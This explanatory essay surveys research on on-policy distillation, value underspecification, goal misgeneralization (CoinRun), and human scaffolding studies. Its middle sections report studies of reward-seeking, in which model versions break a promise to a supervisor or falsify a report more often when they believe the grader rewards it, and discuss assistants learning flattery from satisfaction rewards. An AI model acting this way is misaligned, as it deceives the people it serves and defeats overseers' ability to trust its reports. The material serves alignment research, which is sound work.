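In simple tasks, the scores identify mistakes well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, demonstrates self-distillation on the task of reversing a string, where the teacher and the learner differ most at the wrong characters. The scores work less well on real programs. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked at the token in each program where the self-teacher and the learner disagreed most. In 45 to 71% of cases, that token was unrelated to the program's logic, such as part of a comment. It was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

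Changing that one token still helped. When the researchers swapped in the teacher's preferred token and let the learner continue, 9.9% of the programs were correct, compared with 13.3% when the teacher wrote the rest itself. A different word in a comment can apparently steer the code that follows, even if the original word was not a mistake. The low ceiling of 13.3% also shows the limits of a teacher that is no more capable than its learner.

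Armandpour and colleagues measured usefulness more directly. At points where an answer could continue in several ways, they had the learner finish the answer many times from each continuation and recorded how often it succeeded. From these success rates, they worked out which change in the learner's probabilities would most improve its chance of success. They then computed the cosine similarity between that ideal change and the change the teacher's scores would cause. A value of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

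For a 1.7-billion-parameter learner answering reading comprehension questions, the average was 0.058 on failed attempts and 0.001 on successful ones. The teacher's signal was therefore only slightly helpful on failed attempts and close to pure noise on successful ones. The pattern was similar on general knowledge questions and in case studies on hard mathematics. The size of the disagreement also predicted usefulness poorly, with a correlation below 0.05.

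### Training on fewer tokens

If most scores are noise, discarding some of them at random might help. *DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A 0.6-billion-parameter learner reached 38.4% on a 500-problem test when it trained on a random 80% of tokens, compared with 30.2% on all of them. A learner as large as the teacher reached 72.6% with 30% of tokens and 71.2% with all of them.

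Despite these gains, random deletion is probably not a reliable improvement. The difference for the larger learner amounts to seven problems. For the smaller one, the result reversed in a second comparison in the same paper, which averaged several answers per problem. Training on all tokens scored 35.9% on the same test, while training on a random 40% scored 33.7%. Across seven mathematics tests, the average was 19.4% with all tokens, 17.5% with a random 40% and 9.4% with a random 20%.

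Choosing the tokens carefully works better. Zhao, Xin and colleagues point out a flaw in the log-ratio, which ignores how likely a token was in the first place. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, the score is the same, but the token is implausible under both models. When the researchers kept the 10% of tokens with the largest scores, about a fifth were implausible in this way, and they carried half of the total signal. Replacing them with other high-scoring tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

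DIAL-OPD, the method in the paper, corrects for this by ranking tokens with the formula

$$s_t = |A_t|^{1-\beta}\,|q_t - p_t|^{\beta}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the learner's and the teacher's probabilities. With $\beta = 0$, it ranks tokens by the log-ratio alone. With $\beta = 1$, it uses the plain difference, which is 0.72 for the first token in the example and 0.0009 for the second. Training on the top 40% of tokens with $\beta = 1$ gave an average of 24.7% across the seven tests, about five points more than training on all of them.

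Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, found the same flaw in a different set-up. They used the change that reinforcement learning made to a small model's probabilities to teach other, mostly larger models. Training on only the 10% of positions where the small model had changed most beat training on every position in seven of eight settings and tied in the eighth, though the average gain was only 0.95 percentage points. Training on the positions with the least change left the learner worse than it had started.

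In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) supervised as few as one or two of the thousands of tokens in each attempt. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions and the reverse KL divergence after training, for a 1.7-billion-parameter learner with a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

| Tokens used in training | Accuracy | Divergence from the teacher |
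|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7% | 0.368 |
| All | 27.5% | 0.190 |
| One at random per attempt | 15.6% | 0.299 |
| The one with the lowest score | 26.8% | 0.260 |
| The one with the highest score | 29.0% | 0.750 |
| Both extremes | 28.9% | 0.374 |

For each of nine pairs of learner and teacher, at least one sparse variant matched or beat training on all tokens. This comparison favors the sparse variants, because the researchers tried six and used the best one for each pair. Still, it is notable for even one variant to come close to full training with so few tokens. The result also held for code and partly for Llama models. Gemma and Mistral models did not improve even with all tokens, so the researchers could not test the sparse variants on them.

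*1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) independently tested several selection rules. For one pair of models, picking the extremes beat almost every other rule at budgets of 1% of tokens or less, but no rule was best in all six settings.

Picking the extremes saves memory during training, but it saves the overseer little work because it still has to score every token to find them. An overseer that commented on one random word per answer would correspond to the third row of the table, where the results are much weaker.

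Liu, Xu and colleagues inspected the selected tokens, which had the lowest scores, and found that most were correct but not what the teacher would have written. Only a small fraction were real mathematical errors. The table also shows that, surprisingly, the most accurate learner was the furthest from its teacher, at twice the divergence it had before training. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* offers a possible explanation. It attributes most of the improvement to suppressing improbable tokens, and reports that a method without any teacher also improves reasoning substantially.

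If these findings hold up, on-policy distillation works partly by drawing out abilities the learner already has. This hardly matters for mathematics as long as the answers are right. But when an overseer teaches values, the goal is for the learner to become like it in particular respects, and a better test score would not show that this had happened.

### When to stop scoring an attempt

A token's position in the answer also matters. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied a 30-billion-parameter teacher with learners of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Late in an answer, the teacher's predictions still differed from the smallest learner's on average, but by a similar amount for nearly every token, so the teacher's scores no longer showed which tokens were better than others.

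To detect this, the researchers took the learner's most probable tokens at each point and compared the two to which the teacher gave the highest probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the log-ratio between them is 2.9, a clear preference. If they are 0.45 and 0.40, it is only 0.12. The researchers' program averages this log-ratio over each sentence, looks for a lasting drop, and trains the learner only on the text before it. This raised the smallest learner's average on five tests from 36.8% to 40.1%. Cutting answers off at random points worked less well, so the benefit did not come from shorter training texts alone.

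Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, also found that late tokens add little, but they explain it differently. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter learner repeatedly on the same 64 attempts at one problem, and using more than the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt helped only marginally. They then trained separate copies on four successive blocks of 1,024 tokens. Each copy closed about 92% of the gap to the teacher on its own block, including the last one, so the learner could learn from late tokens. But each copy also closed 46.5 to 70.4% of the gap on the blocks it had not trained on, because what the learner could learn from late tokens was mostly what it had already learned from early ones.

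Both explanations may be right, since one teacher was much larger than its learner and the other was the same size. Yao and colleagues use the overlap by cutting off all attempts in a batch at a random length, usually a short one. Their learner did slightly better in mathematics with about 45% of the usual compute per update, and remained competitive in code with about 60%.

### Sparse rewards first, dense teaching second

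Selecting tokens makes dense teaching more efficient but leaves open when to use it. Xu and colleagues recommend using scarce checkable problems to train a strong model that can explore, then using dense teaching to compress what it finds into a small model.

Their procedure trains a large teacher with reinforcement learning, fine-tunes the learner on the teacher's answers, and then trains the learner further with on-policy distillation. If any problems are left over, the learner can then do reinforcement learning of its own. For the distillation to work, the teacher must be close to the best achievable reward, which is the purpose of its reinforcement learning. The learner's answers must also overlap enough with the teacher's for the scores to be stable, which is the purpose of the fine-tuning.

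Xu and colleagues tested the procedure by leaving out one stage at a time. The learner had 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher had 8 billion.

| Training | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the learner, no teacher | 75.9% |
| Teacher without the extra reinforcement learning, then both distillation stages | 71.5% |
| Teacher with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on its answers only | 76.0% |
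| Teacher with reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation only | 77.6% |
| Teacher with reinforcement learning, then both distillation stages | 79.3% |

A larger teacher was worse than no teacher unless it had first learned from rewards on these problems. The same order appeared in code and with a Llama learner of 8 billion parameters and a teacher of 70 billion. The Llama learner scored 55.4% with the unimproved teacher, 59.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 62.1% with the improved teacher. Sparse rewards became useful to the small learner again after distillation. In a run that held back half of the problems for the final stage, they raised its score from 75.4% to 78.5%, while more practice on the old problems barely helped.

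The comparison holds the number of labelled problems fixed, but not the amount of computation. Reinforcement learning takes more computation on an 8-billion-parameter teacher than on a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, so a developer with many labelled problems and little hardware might choose differently.

Other experiments support the conditions more than they support the division of labour. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* likewise concludes that the teacher must have abilities new to the learner and that the two must reason in compatible ways. But the explorer can be the smaller model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues used the changes in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to raise an 8-billion-parameter learner from 55.4% to 57.1% on competition problems.

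Dense teaching can do more than compress the teacher's abilities into the learner. In one of Liu, Xu and colleagues' pairs, a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 46.8%, and its 8-billion-parameter learner rose from 19.3% to 47.5% with all tokens and 49.3% with two tokens per attempt. SDPO doesn't divide exploring and teaching between models, since one model explores and then teaches itself. The principle holds up best on the order of training, in which outcome rewards or feedback from running the code first establish what works, and token scores then spread it efficiently.

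That order works only if the reward measures the right thing. If a strong explorer in the shop learns from customer satisfaction that flattery works, on-policy distillation will pass on the flattery as efficiently as it passes on algebra. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL divergence "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This protects against the learner gaming its teacher, but it doesn't help if the teacher has learned the wrong value.

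## How sparse feedback leaves values open

Even a reward that measures the right thing can leave a learner with the wrong value. If every honest answer in training also pleased the customer, the scores fit equally well with a learner that values honesty and one that values pleasing people. This is called underspecification, meaning that the training signal fits several values or policies that differ in new situations.

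### Two features that always agree

Suppose the training data $D$ contain situations $x$, actions $y$ and scores $r$. The set of reward functions that fit them is

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{R : R(x,y) = r \ \text{ for every } (x,y,r) \in D\}$$

The data underspecify the value if this set contains two functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, that recommend different actions in some new situation $x'$:

$$\arg\max_y R_1(x',y) \neq \arg\max_y R_2(x',y)$$

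Functions that assign different numbers are not a problem if they always lead to the same action. The definition can also be applied to policies by checking whether any two that earn the top score in training act differently elsewhere.

Let $h$ be 1 when the shop's assistant answers honestly and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 when the customer leaves satisfied and 0 otherwise. Suppose $h$ and $s$ are equal in every training case, and the overseer scores a case 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. Then the reward function $R_w = wh + (1-w)s$ fits the scores for any weight $w$.

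| Case | $h$ | $s$ | Honesty only ($w=1$) | Mixture ($w=0.4$) | Satisfaction only ($w=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: admits a fault, customer is grateful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: hides a fault, customer finds out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New: admits a fault, customer is annoyed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New: hides a fault, customer never notices | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

With a weight above 0.5, the learner admits the fault in the new situation. With a weight below 0.5, it hides it.

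The learner's starting point can determine which weights it ends up with. Suppose it predicts scores with the formula $ah + bs$, and training adjusts $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent to reduce the squared error. Because $h$ and $s are equal in every training case, each update changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6, which fits every score perfectly and favours hiding the fault. A million more cases of the same kind would not change these weights. One new case in which an honest answer annoys the customer and still scores 1 would, with enough repetition, move $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0.

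Language models have billions of parameters instead of two, but what they learned earlier can similarly determine which values they learn when feedback is sparse, as midtraining did for the ship dispatchers. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes the same point about reinforcement learning, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics in which a strategy that is already common when training starts earns more reward and becomes more common.

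### The coin at the end of the level

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem across machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier many times and changed only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. Models that detect eye disease likewise diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data. The training data left the models' behavior on these unfamiliar images open, so it depended on the random seed.

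*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) contains the best-known demonstration for agents that pursue goals. Goal misgeneralization means an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end.

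The reward function in this experiment correctly rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. The agent also collected plenty of reward, unlike one that fails every attempt, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" produced the same amount. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, and no step provided evidence for one goal over the other.

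Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training data didn't indicate which.

Varying the coin's position in training solved most of the problem. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the less often the agent missed it in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent still went for coins anywhere in the level. This much variation was enough because it made running to the wall a worse strategy than looking for the coin.

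New cases can help even without scores. In the 2023 experiment, one agent kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information, and it learned to pursue the coin. However, unscored levels can only show that the coin and the wall are separate things, so the learning algorithm has to assume which one the designer wanted.

More recent work tries to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features helped drive the agents' behaviour in those environments. This would be a problem for the shop if a customer's smile is easier to detect than the truth of an answer. But a coin is a much simpler goal than honesty, and results from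 games may not carry over to language models.

### Learning to please the grader

One rival value, pleasing the grader, fits the scores from every possible training case. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as an overseer that gives only outcome rewards. A learner that always does what the grader scores highest gets the maximum reward by definition. An honest learner can at best match that reward, and it earns less whenever the grader makes a mistake. If the shop's overseer wrongly prefers flattery in 50 of 1,000 conversations, an honest assistant earns 950 points and one that pleases the grader earns 1,000.

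*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general principle that training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes training to select it. The motive behind the behaviour doesn't affect the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that this makes several motivations comparably plausible, of which wanting reward is only one, and that these motivations carry different risks.

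Reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, is easy to confuse with reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with examples. A game-playing boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, although it has no concept of reward. A programming model that decides not to fake its test results, because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking anything. Its scores don't show that it is seeking reward, because it does exactly what its developers want.

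To detect such a motive, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. For each claim they wanted a model to believe, they fine-tuned it on about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, written as though the claim were true. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

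One copy of a model trained on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code has the feature $f$. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, and the second term is for the copy that believes the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the gap is positive.

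The documents had to describe the two parties as disagreeing because a model may otherwise assume they agree. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and trained it further on documents in which European law favours comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law and started using comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

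Coding style has nothing to do with values, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty | Believes the reverse |
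|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The first column suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude instead that reinforcement learning had made the model more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying a report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports both tests.

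There is good evidence that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The grader gap of gpt-oss-120b also rose from 33 percentage points before training in reward hacking to 86 points after it.

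The o3 results are less certain. The trend was stronger on some coding tests than on others, and all the versions came from a single training run. As a side effect of the documents, both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the model had before the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reward-seeking is therefore a possible result of outcome rewards, and it may depend on the model and how much reinforcement learning it has had.

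### More varied training can help the wrong strategy

More varied training could encourage reward-seeking, even though CoinRun suggests varying the training cases until the rival goal stops working. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

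Intuitively, a narrow habit gets practice only where it applies. Suppose a model succeeds 1,000 times at one kind of task. Both a habit specific to that task and the general strategy of working out what the grader checks could be rewarded up to 1,000 times. If the successes are spread over 100 kinds of task, each narrow habit is rewarded about ten times, while the general strategy can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

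*Physics of RL* arrives at a similar hypothesis by studying a simple mathematical model of the same question. In that model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training makes it dominate by the end. The argument favours any strategy that applies across many tasks, which would include a real commitment to honesty. The learner's dispositions before training may decide which strategy dominates.

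Varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the wall lost points when the coin was somewhere else. Højmark and colleagues argue that a learner that aims to please its grader, and correctly predicts what the grader will reward, loses nothing when the cases vary, because the grader scores the new cases too. A learner that mispredicts the grader loses points, so variety could still help if honest behaviour is easier to get right than the grader's preferences.

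Punishing such a learner's misbehaviour may not remove the motive behind it either. The learner can change its belief about what earns reward in that setting and still aim to earn reward.

### Does denser guidance settle the value?

Scoring every step settles one kind of ambiguity that a single score leaves open. Suppose an answer contains an honest sentence that doesn't please the customer and a flattering one that does, and the whole answer scores 1. In the earlier formula, this shows only that $a + b = 1$. If the overseer instead scores the sentences separately, giving the honest one 1 and the flattering one 0, the scores give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

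But if every sentence is both honest and pleasing, 1,000 sentence scores just repeat the equation $a + b = 1$ 1,000 times. The table of features has two identical columns, so its rank is 1 no matter how many rows it has. Denser guidance adds rows, but the rank rises to 2 only if the two features differ in some row.

In CoinRun, too, an overseer could have dictated every step and jump, and its instructions would have been the same whether the intended goal was the coin or the wall. The agent might have learned to play much sooner without learning any more about which goal was intended.

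On-policy training can help here because it changes which cases the overseer sees. An honest teacher never writes flattery, so its demonstrations contain no pleasing lies. If the learner tries one, honesty and satisfaction conflict, and the overseer can then mark the answer down. Most of the benefit comes from having this new case, so even a single score for the whole answer would provide information about which of the two to value.

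### When every action is known

A teacher's full probabilities contain more information than its choices because they also show how strongly it prefers one action to another. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far unlimited data of various kinds could narrow down a reward function. One kind came from a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with higher expected value exponentially more often. Even an observer who knew this agent's probability for every action in every state could not recover its reward function exactly.

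Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. The observer cannot detect potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. Leaving a state cancels the reward added for entering it, so the agent's best choices stay the same even if the environment changes.

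The observer also cannot distinguish between different values the agent might place on an action's outcomes if the average is the same. This can matter a great deal. Suppose the shop's assistant can either recommend an insurance policy that helps 90% of customers and harms 10%, or say nothing, which it values at 0.

| What the assistant values | Reward if the policy helps | Reward if it harms | Average when 10% are harmed | Average when 50% are harmed |
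|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's welfare | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Making recommendations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both assistants recommend the policy equally often as long as it harms 10% of customers. If the insurer changes its terms so that the policy harms half of them, the first assistant mostly stops recommending it, while the second keeps recommending it. Complete data from one environment can therefore fit two values that lead to different behaviour in another environment.

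Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent's actions reflect its values in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) do not make this assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They write an agent's policy, which is all an observer can see, as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is what the agent wants and $p$ is its planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions.

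An overseer that always admits faults might have honesty as its goal and choose actions that serve it. It might also have concealment as its goal and always choose the worst action for that goal, or have no goal and follow a fixed rule. These explanations predict the same actions in every possible situation, so no amount of observation can separate them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd combinations of a planner (the way of choosing actions) and a reward (the goal) can be about as simple as the simplest combination that fits the behaviour.

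Real guidance covers only some situations and contains mistakes. To extend it to new situations, the learner has to separate what the overseer wanted from what the overseer got wrong, and the overseer's behaviour alone does not determine which is which. The learner's choice of explanation for that behaviour would not matter if it could copy the overseer in every situation it will ever meet.

### What to add instead

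When different values lead to the same choices in the training data, the most direct remedy is to add cases in which those values conflict. The 164 demonstrations that reversed the ship dispatchers' choices were such cases. OpenAI built a reinforcement learning dataset on the same principle, with realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives. Like tests that put values in conflict, these training cases rule out only the rival values that someone thought of, and the overseer also has to judge the cases correctly.

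Explanations can reach further because a stated reason also applies to cases nobody has built. They can also help a learner choose between values that fit the same behaviour, so two models given different explanations can learn different values from the same preferences about cheese. But an explanation works only if the learner takes it as a true account of what the overseer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, and their proof covers explanations because words are behaviour too. In practice the assumption may be mild for a language model, which has learned a lot from human writing about how people's reasons relate to their actions.

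Of the motives that could compete with honesty, pleasing the grader is the hardest to rule out, because it never scores lower than honesty. The two score the same when the grader is right, and honesty scores lower when the grader is wrong. Developers can test for this motive by changing what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, but adding the test results to the reward would turn the test into another grader for the model to please. Developers can also try to establish honesty before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

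## What studies of human learners found about guidance and its withdrawal

An overseer that starts with dense guidance has to decide when to reduce it. Educational psychologists have studied this question with human learners for decades, usually by teaching similar groups the same material with more or less help. Most of their experiments use mathematics, physics or technical training, so they show how people acquire skills. Evidence on how people come to hold values is much scarcer.

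### Help that becomes a hindrance

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps novices can hinder more advanced learners. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller demonstrated it in 1998 with trainees learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some trainees studied diagrams with explanations printed inside them, and others studied the diagrams alone. The researchers compared the two formats when the trainees were novices, and again after the same intensive training had made them all relative experts.

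*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reports a comparison of trainees given diagrams with explanations and trainees given plain diagrams. Among novices, the group with explanations scored higher on average, by 1.67 standard deviations on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on a test of finding faults. After the training, that group scored lower by 0.44 and 0.88, and trainees rated the plain diagrams as easier to process.

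Kalyuga and colleagues then compared other kinds of guidance in the same way. A positive number in the table means the group with more guidance did better.

| More guidance | Less guidance | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated diagrams with a spoken explanation | Animated diagrams alone | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples of programs for relay circuits | Problems to solve | +0.90 | +0.23 |
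| Worked examples of equations for relay circuits | Designing circuits freely | +0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worked examples of equations for relay circuits | Problems to solve | −0.26 | −0.75 |

The benefit of guidance fell in every row, but guidance became harmful in only two. With the relay programs, the worked examples merely lost most of their advantage. The trainees in the last row already knew something about the task, and the examples never helped them.

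In this research, "expertise" means familiarity with one kind of task, which a few weeks of training can produce. Kalyuga also points out in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that although the ranking of teaching methods reverses between novices and advanced learners, the advanced learners usually still outperform the novices under every method.

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect, pooling 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with 5,924 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports their main results. Strong support beat weak support by 0.505 standard deviations for learners with little prior knowledge, but did worse by 0.428 for learners with much prior knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with strong support outscored about 69% of novices with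 weak support, while the average advanced learner with strong support outscored only about 33% of advanced learners with weak support.

The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools. The weaker result in the humanities is a reason for caution in applying the finding to values, since questions about honesty or fairness are more like interpreting a text than analyzing a circuit.

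In an experiment with 93 statistics students, *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) found the reversal when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. An overseer that tested only whether its learner remembered the lesson might therefore miss the harm.

Some learners know too little to use the help. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* describes a training in how to combine a text with its illustrations. The training improved recall only for learners who already knew enough about the subject, and it did nothing for the others or even held them back. The best amount of guidance may therefore not fall steadily from the first lesson to the last. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* also cites research in which worked examples of mathematical argument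 helped the better-prepared students most.

### The working-memory explanation

Kalyuga explains the reversal with cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory. Working memory holds only the few pieces of information a person can consciously process at once. Long-term memory has no such limit and stores knowledge in organised units called schemas. A whole schema takes up only one place in working memory, which makes complex tasks manageable. Someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can quickly work out 25 × 25 × 4, while someone who doesn't has to keep several intermediate results in mind.

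Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than weekend players do, because they recognise familiar patterns. They lose this advantage when the position could not come from a real game.

A novice who has no schema for a problem has to search for a solution. Keeping track of the starting point, the goal and the difference between them leaves little capacity for noticing how the solution works. A worked example removes the need to search by showing every step. For advanced learners, the same example repeats what their schema already provides, but they still have to read it and check it against that schema, which uses capacity that could have gone to something new.

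Kalyuga uses readers of Shakespeare to show how guidance can hinder experts. Novices learned more from extracts with a modern translation and notes after each line than from the original text alone. Shakespeare experts did better without the notes. Experts who received the notes reported a higher mental load, and they apparently could not help comparing the notes with their own interpretations.

The theory also explains some of the exceptions. In a chemistry simulation, pictures of burners and weights helped novices but hindered advanced students when only two properties of a gas varied. When three varied, the pictures helped both groups, presumably because the task was hard enough that even the advanced students were effectively novices.

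But the evidence that working memory is the cause is mostly indirect, because researchers usually infer overload from test scores and learners' own ratings of difficulty. In some studies, novices learned less from imagining the steps of a solution than from reading them, which cognitive load theory explains as overload. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a commentary on an early review of the research, suggests that these novices had nothing in memory to imagine. It adds that too much help deprives advanced learners of practice. *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Koedinger and colleagues, 2010) offers another simple explanation, that novices get the information they need for generalising more quickly from examples than from problems.

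### Taking a scaffold down

Guidance that helps at first but harms later should be temporary. In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross used the word "scaffolding" for this kind of help in a study of how a tutor taught young children to build a wooden pyramid. The tutor took over the parts of the task a child couldn't do and left the rest to the child.

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scaffolding from help in general by three features: the tutor adjusts support to what the learner has just shown, reduces it over time and hands over responsibility for the task. In practice, the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success.

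Help that is never withdrawn can make learners look more capable than they are. Hou, Lee and colleagues cite research in which students with an AI assistant did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. In other studies, novice programmers with a code generator wrote more working programs but did not learn more. Learners therefore have to be tested without the help to find out whether they have acquired the skill.

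A faded worked example applies scaffolding to written problems. Suppose a student has to find the total resistance of two loudspeakers, of 16 and 8 ohms, connected in parallel to a 6-volt battery. The table shows how the help disappears over four such problems. In real lessons, the numbers and the story would change each time.

| Problem | Current through each speaker | Total current | Total resistance |
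|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown: 6 ÷ 16 = 0.375 A and 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 A | Shown: 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 A | Shown: 6 ÷ 1.125 ≈ 5.3 ohms |
| 2 | Shown | Shown | Student solves |
| 3 | Shown | Student solves | Student solves |
| 4 | Student solves | Student solves | Student solves |

Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tested this procedure in two ninth-grade physics classes in Germany. A class of 20 received four problems that faded as in the table. A class of 15 received two pairs, each a complete example followed by a problem with no help. Each class saw six worked steps and solved six, so only the order differed.

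Two days later, the class with fading scored 79% on problems of the same type, compared with 62% for the other class. On problems with a different structure, it scored 36% compared with 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small classes. The teacher was one of the researchers and knew which result the team expected. A second experiment randomly assigned 54 university students to the two methods, with fading that removed the first step of each solution before the others. Fading again improved performance on similar problems, and the analysis suggested that this was because students made fewer errors while learning.

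### Fading by timetable or by performance

A fixed timetable withdraws help whether or not the student is keeping up. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared this approach with adaptive fading in a lesson on parallel circuits for 65 high-school students. Each student had up to 20 minutes and at most eight three-step problems.

On the fixed timetable, the first two problems were complete examples, and the number of missing steps rose by one after every second problem. In the adaptive version, only the first problem was a complete example, and the second left out the last step. From then on, a student who solved all the missing steps had to solve one more in the next problem. If a student got a step wrong, the next problem had that step and all earlier ones worked out. For example, a student who had to solve the second and third steps and got the second wrong would next solve only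 the third.

| Measure | Fixed fading | Adaptive fading |
|---|---|---|
| Score on problems of the same type | 87 | 95 |
| Score on problems with a different structure | 7 | 20 |
| Worked steps seen | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Steps attempted by the student | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Practice time | 18 min 10 s | 16 min 20 s |

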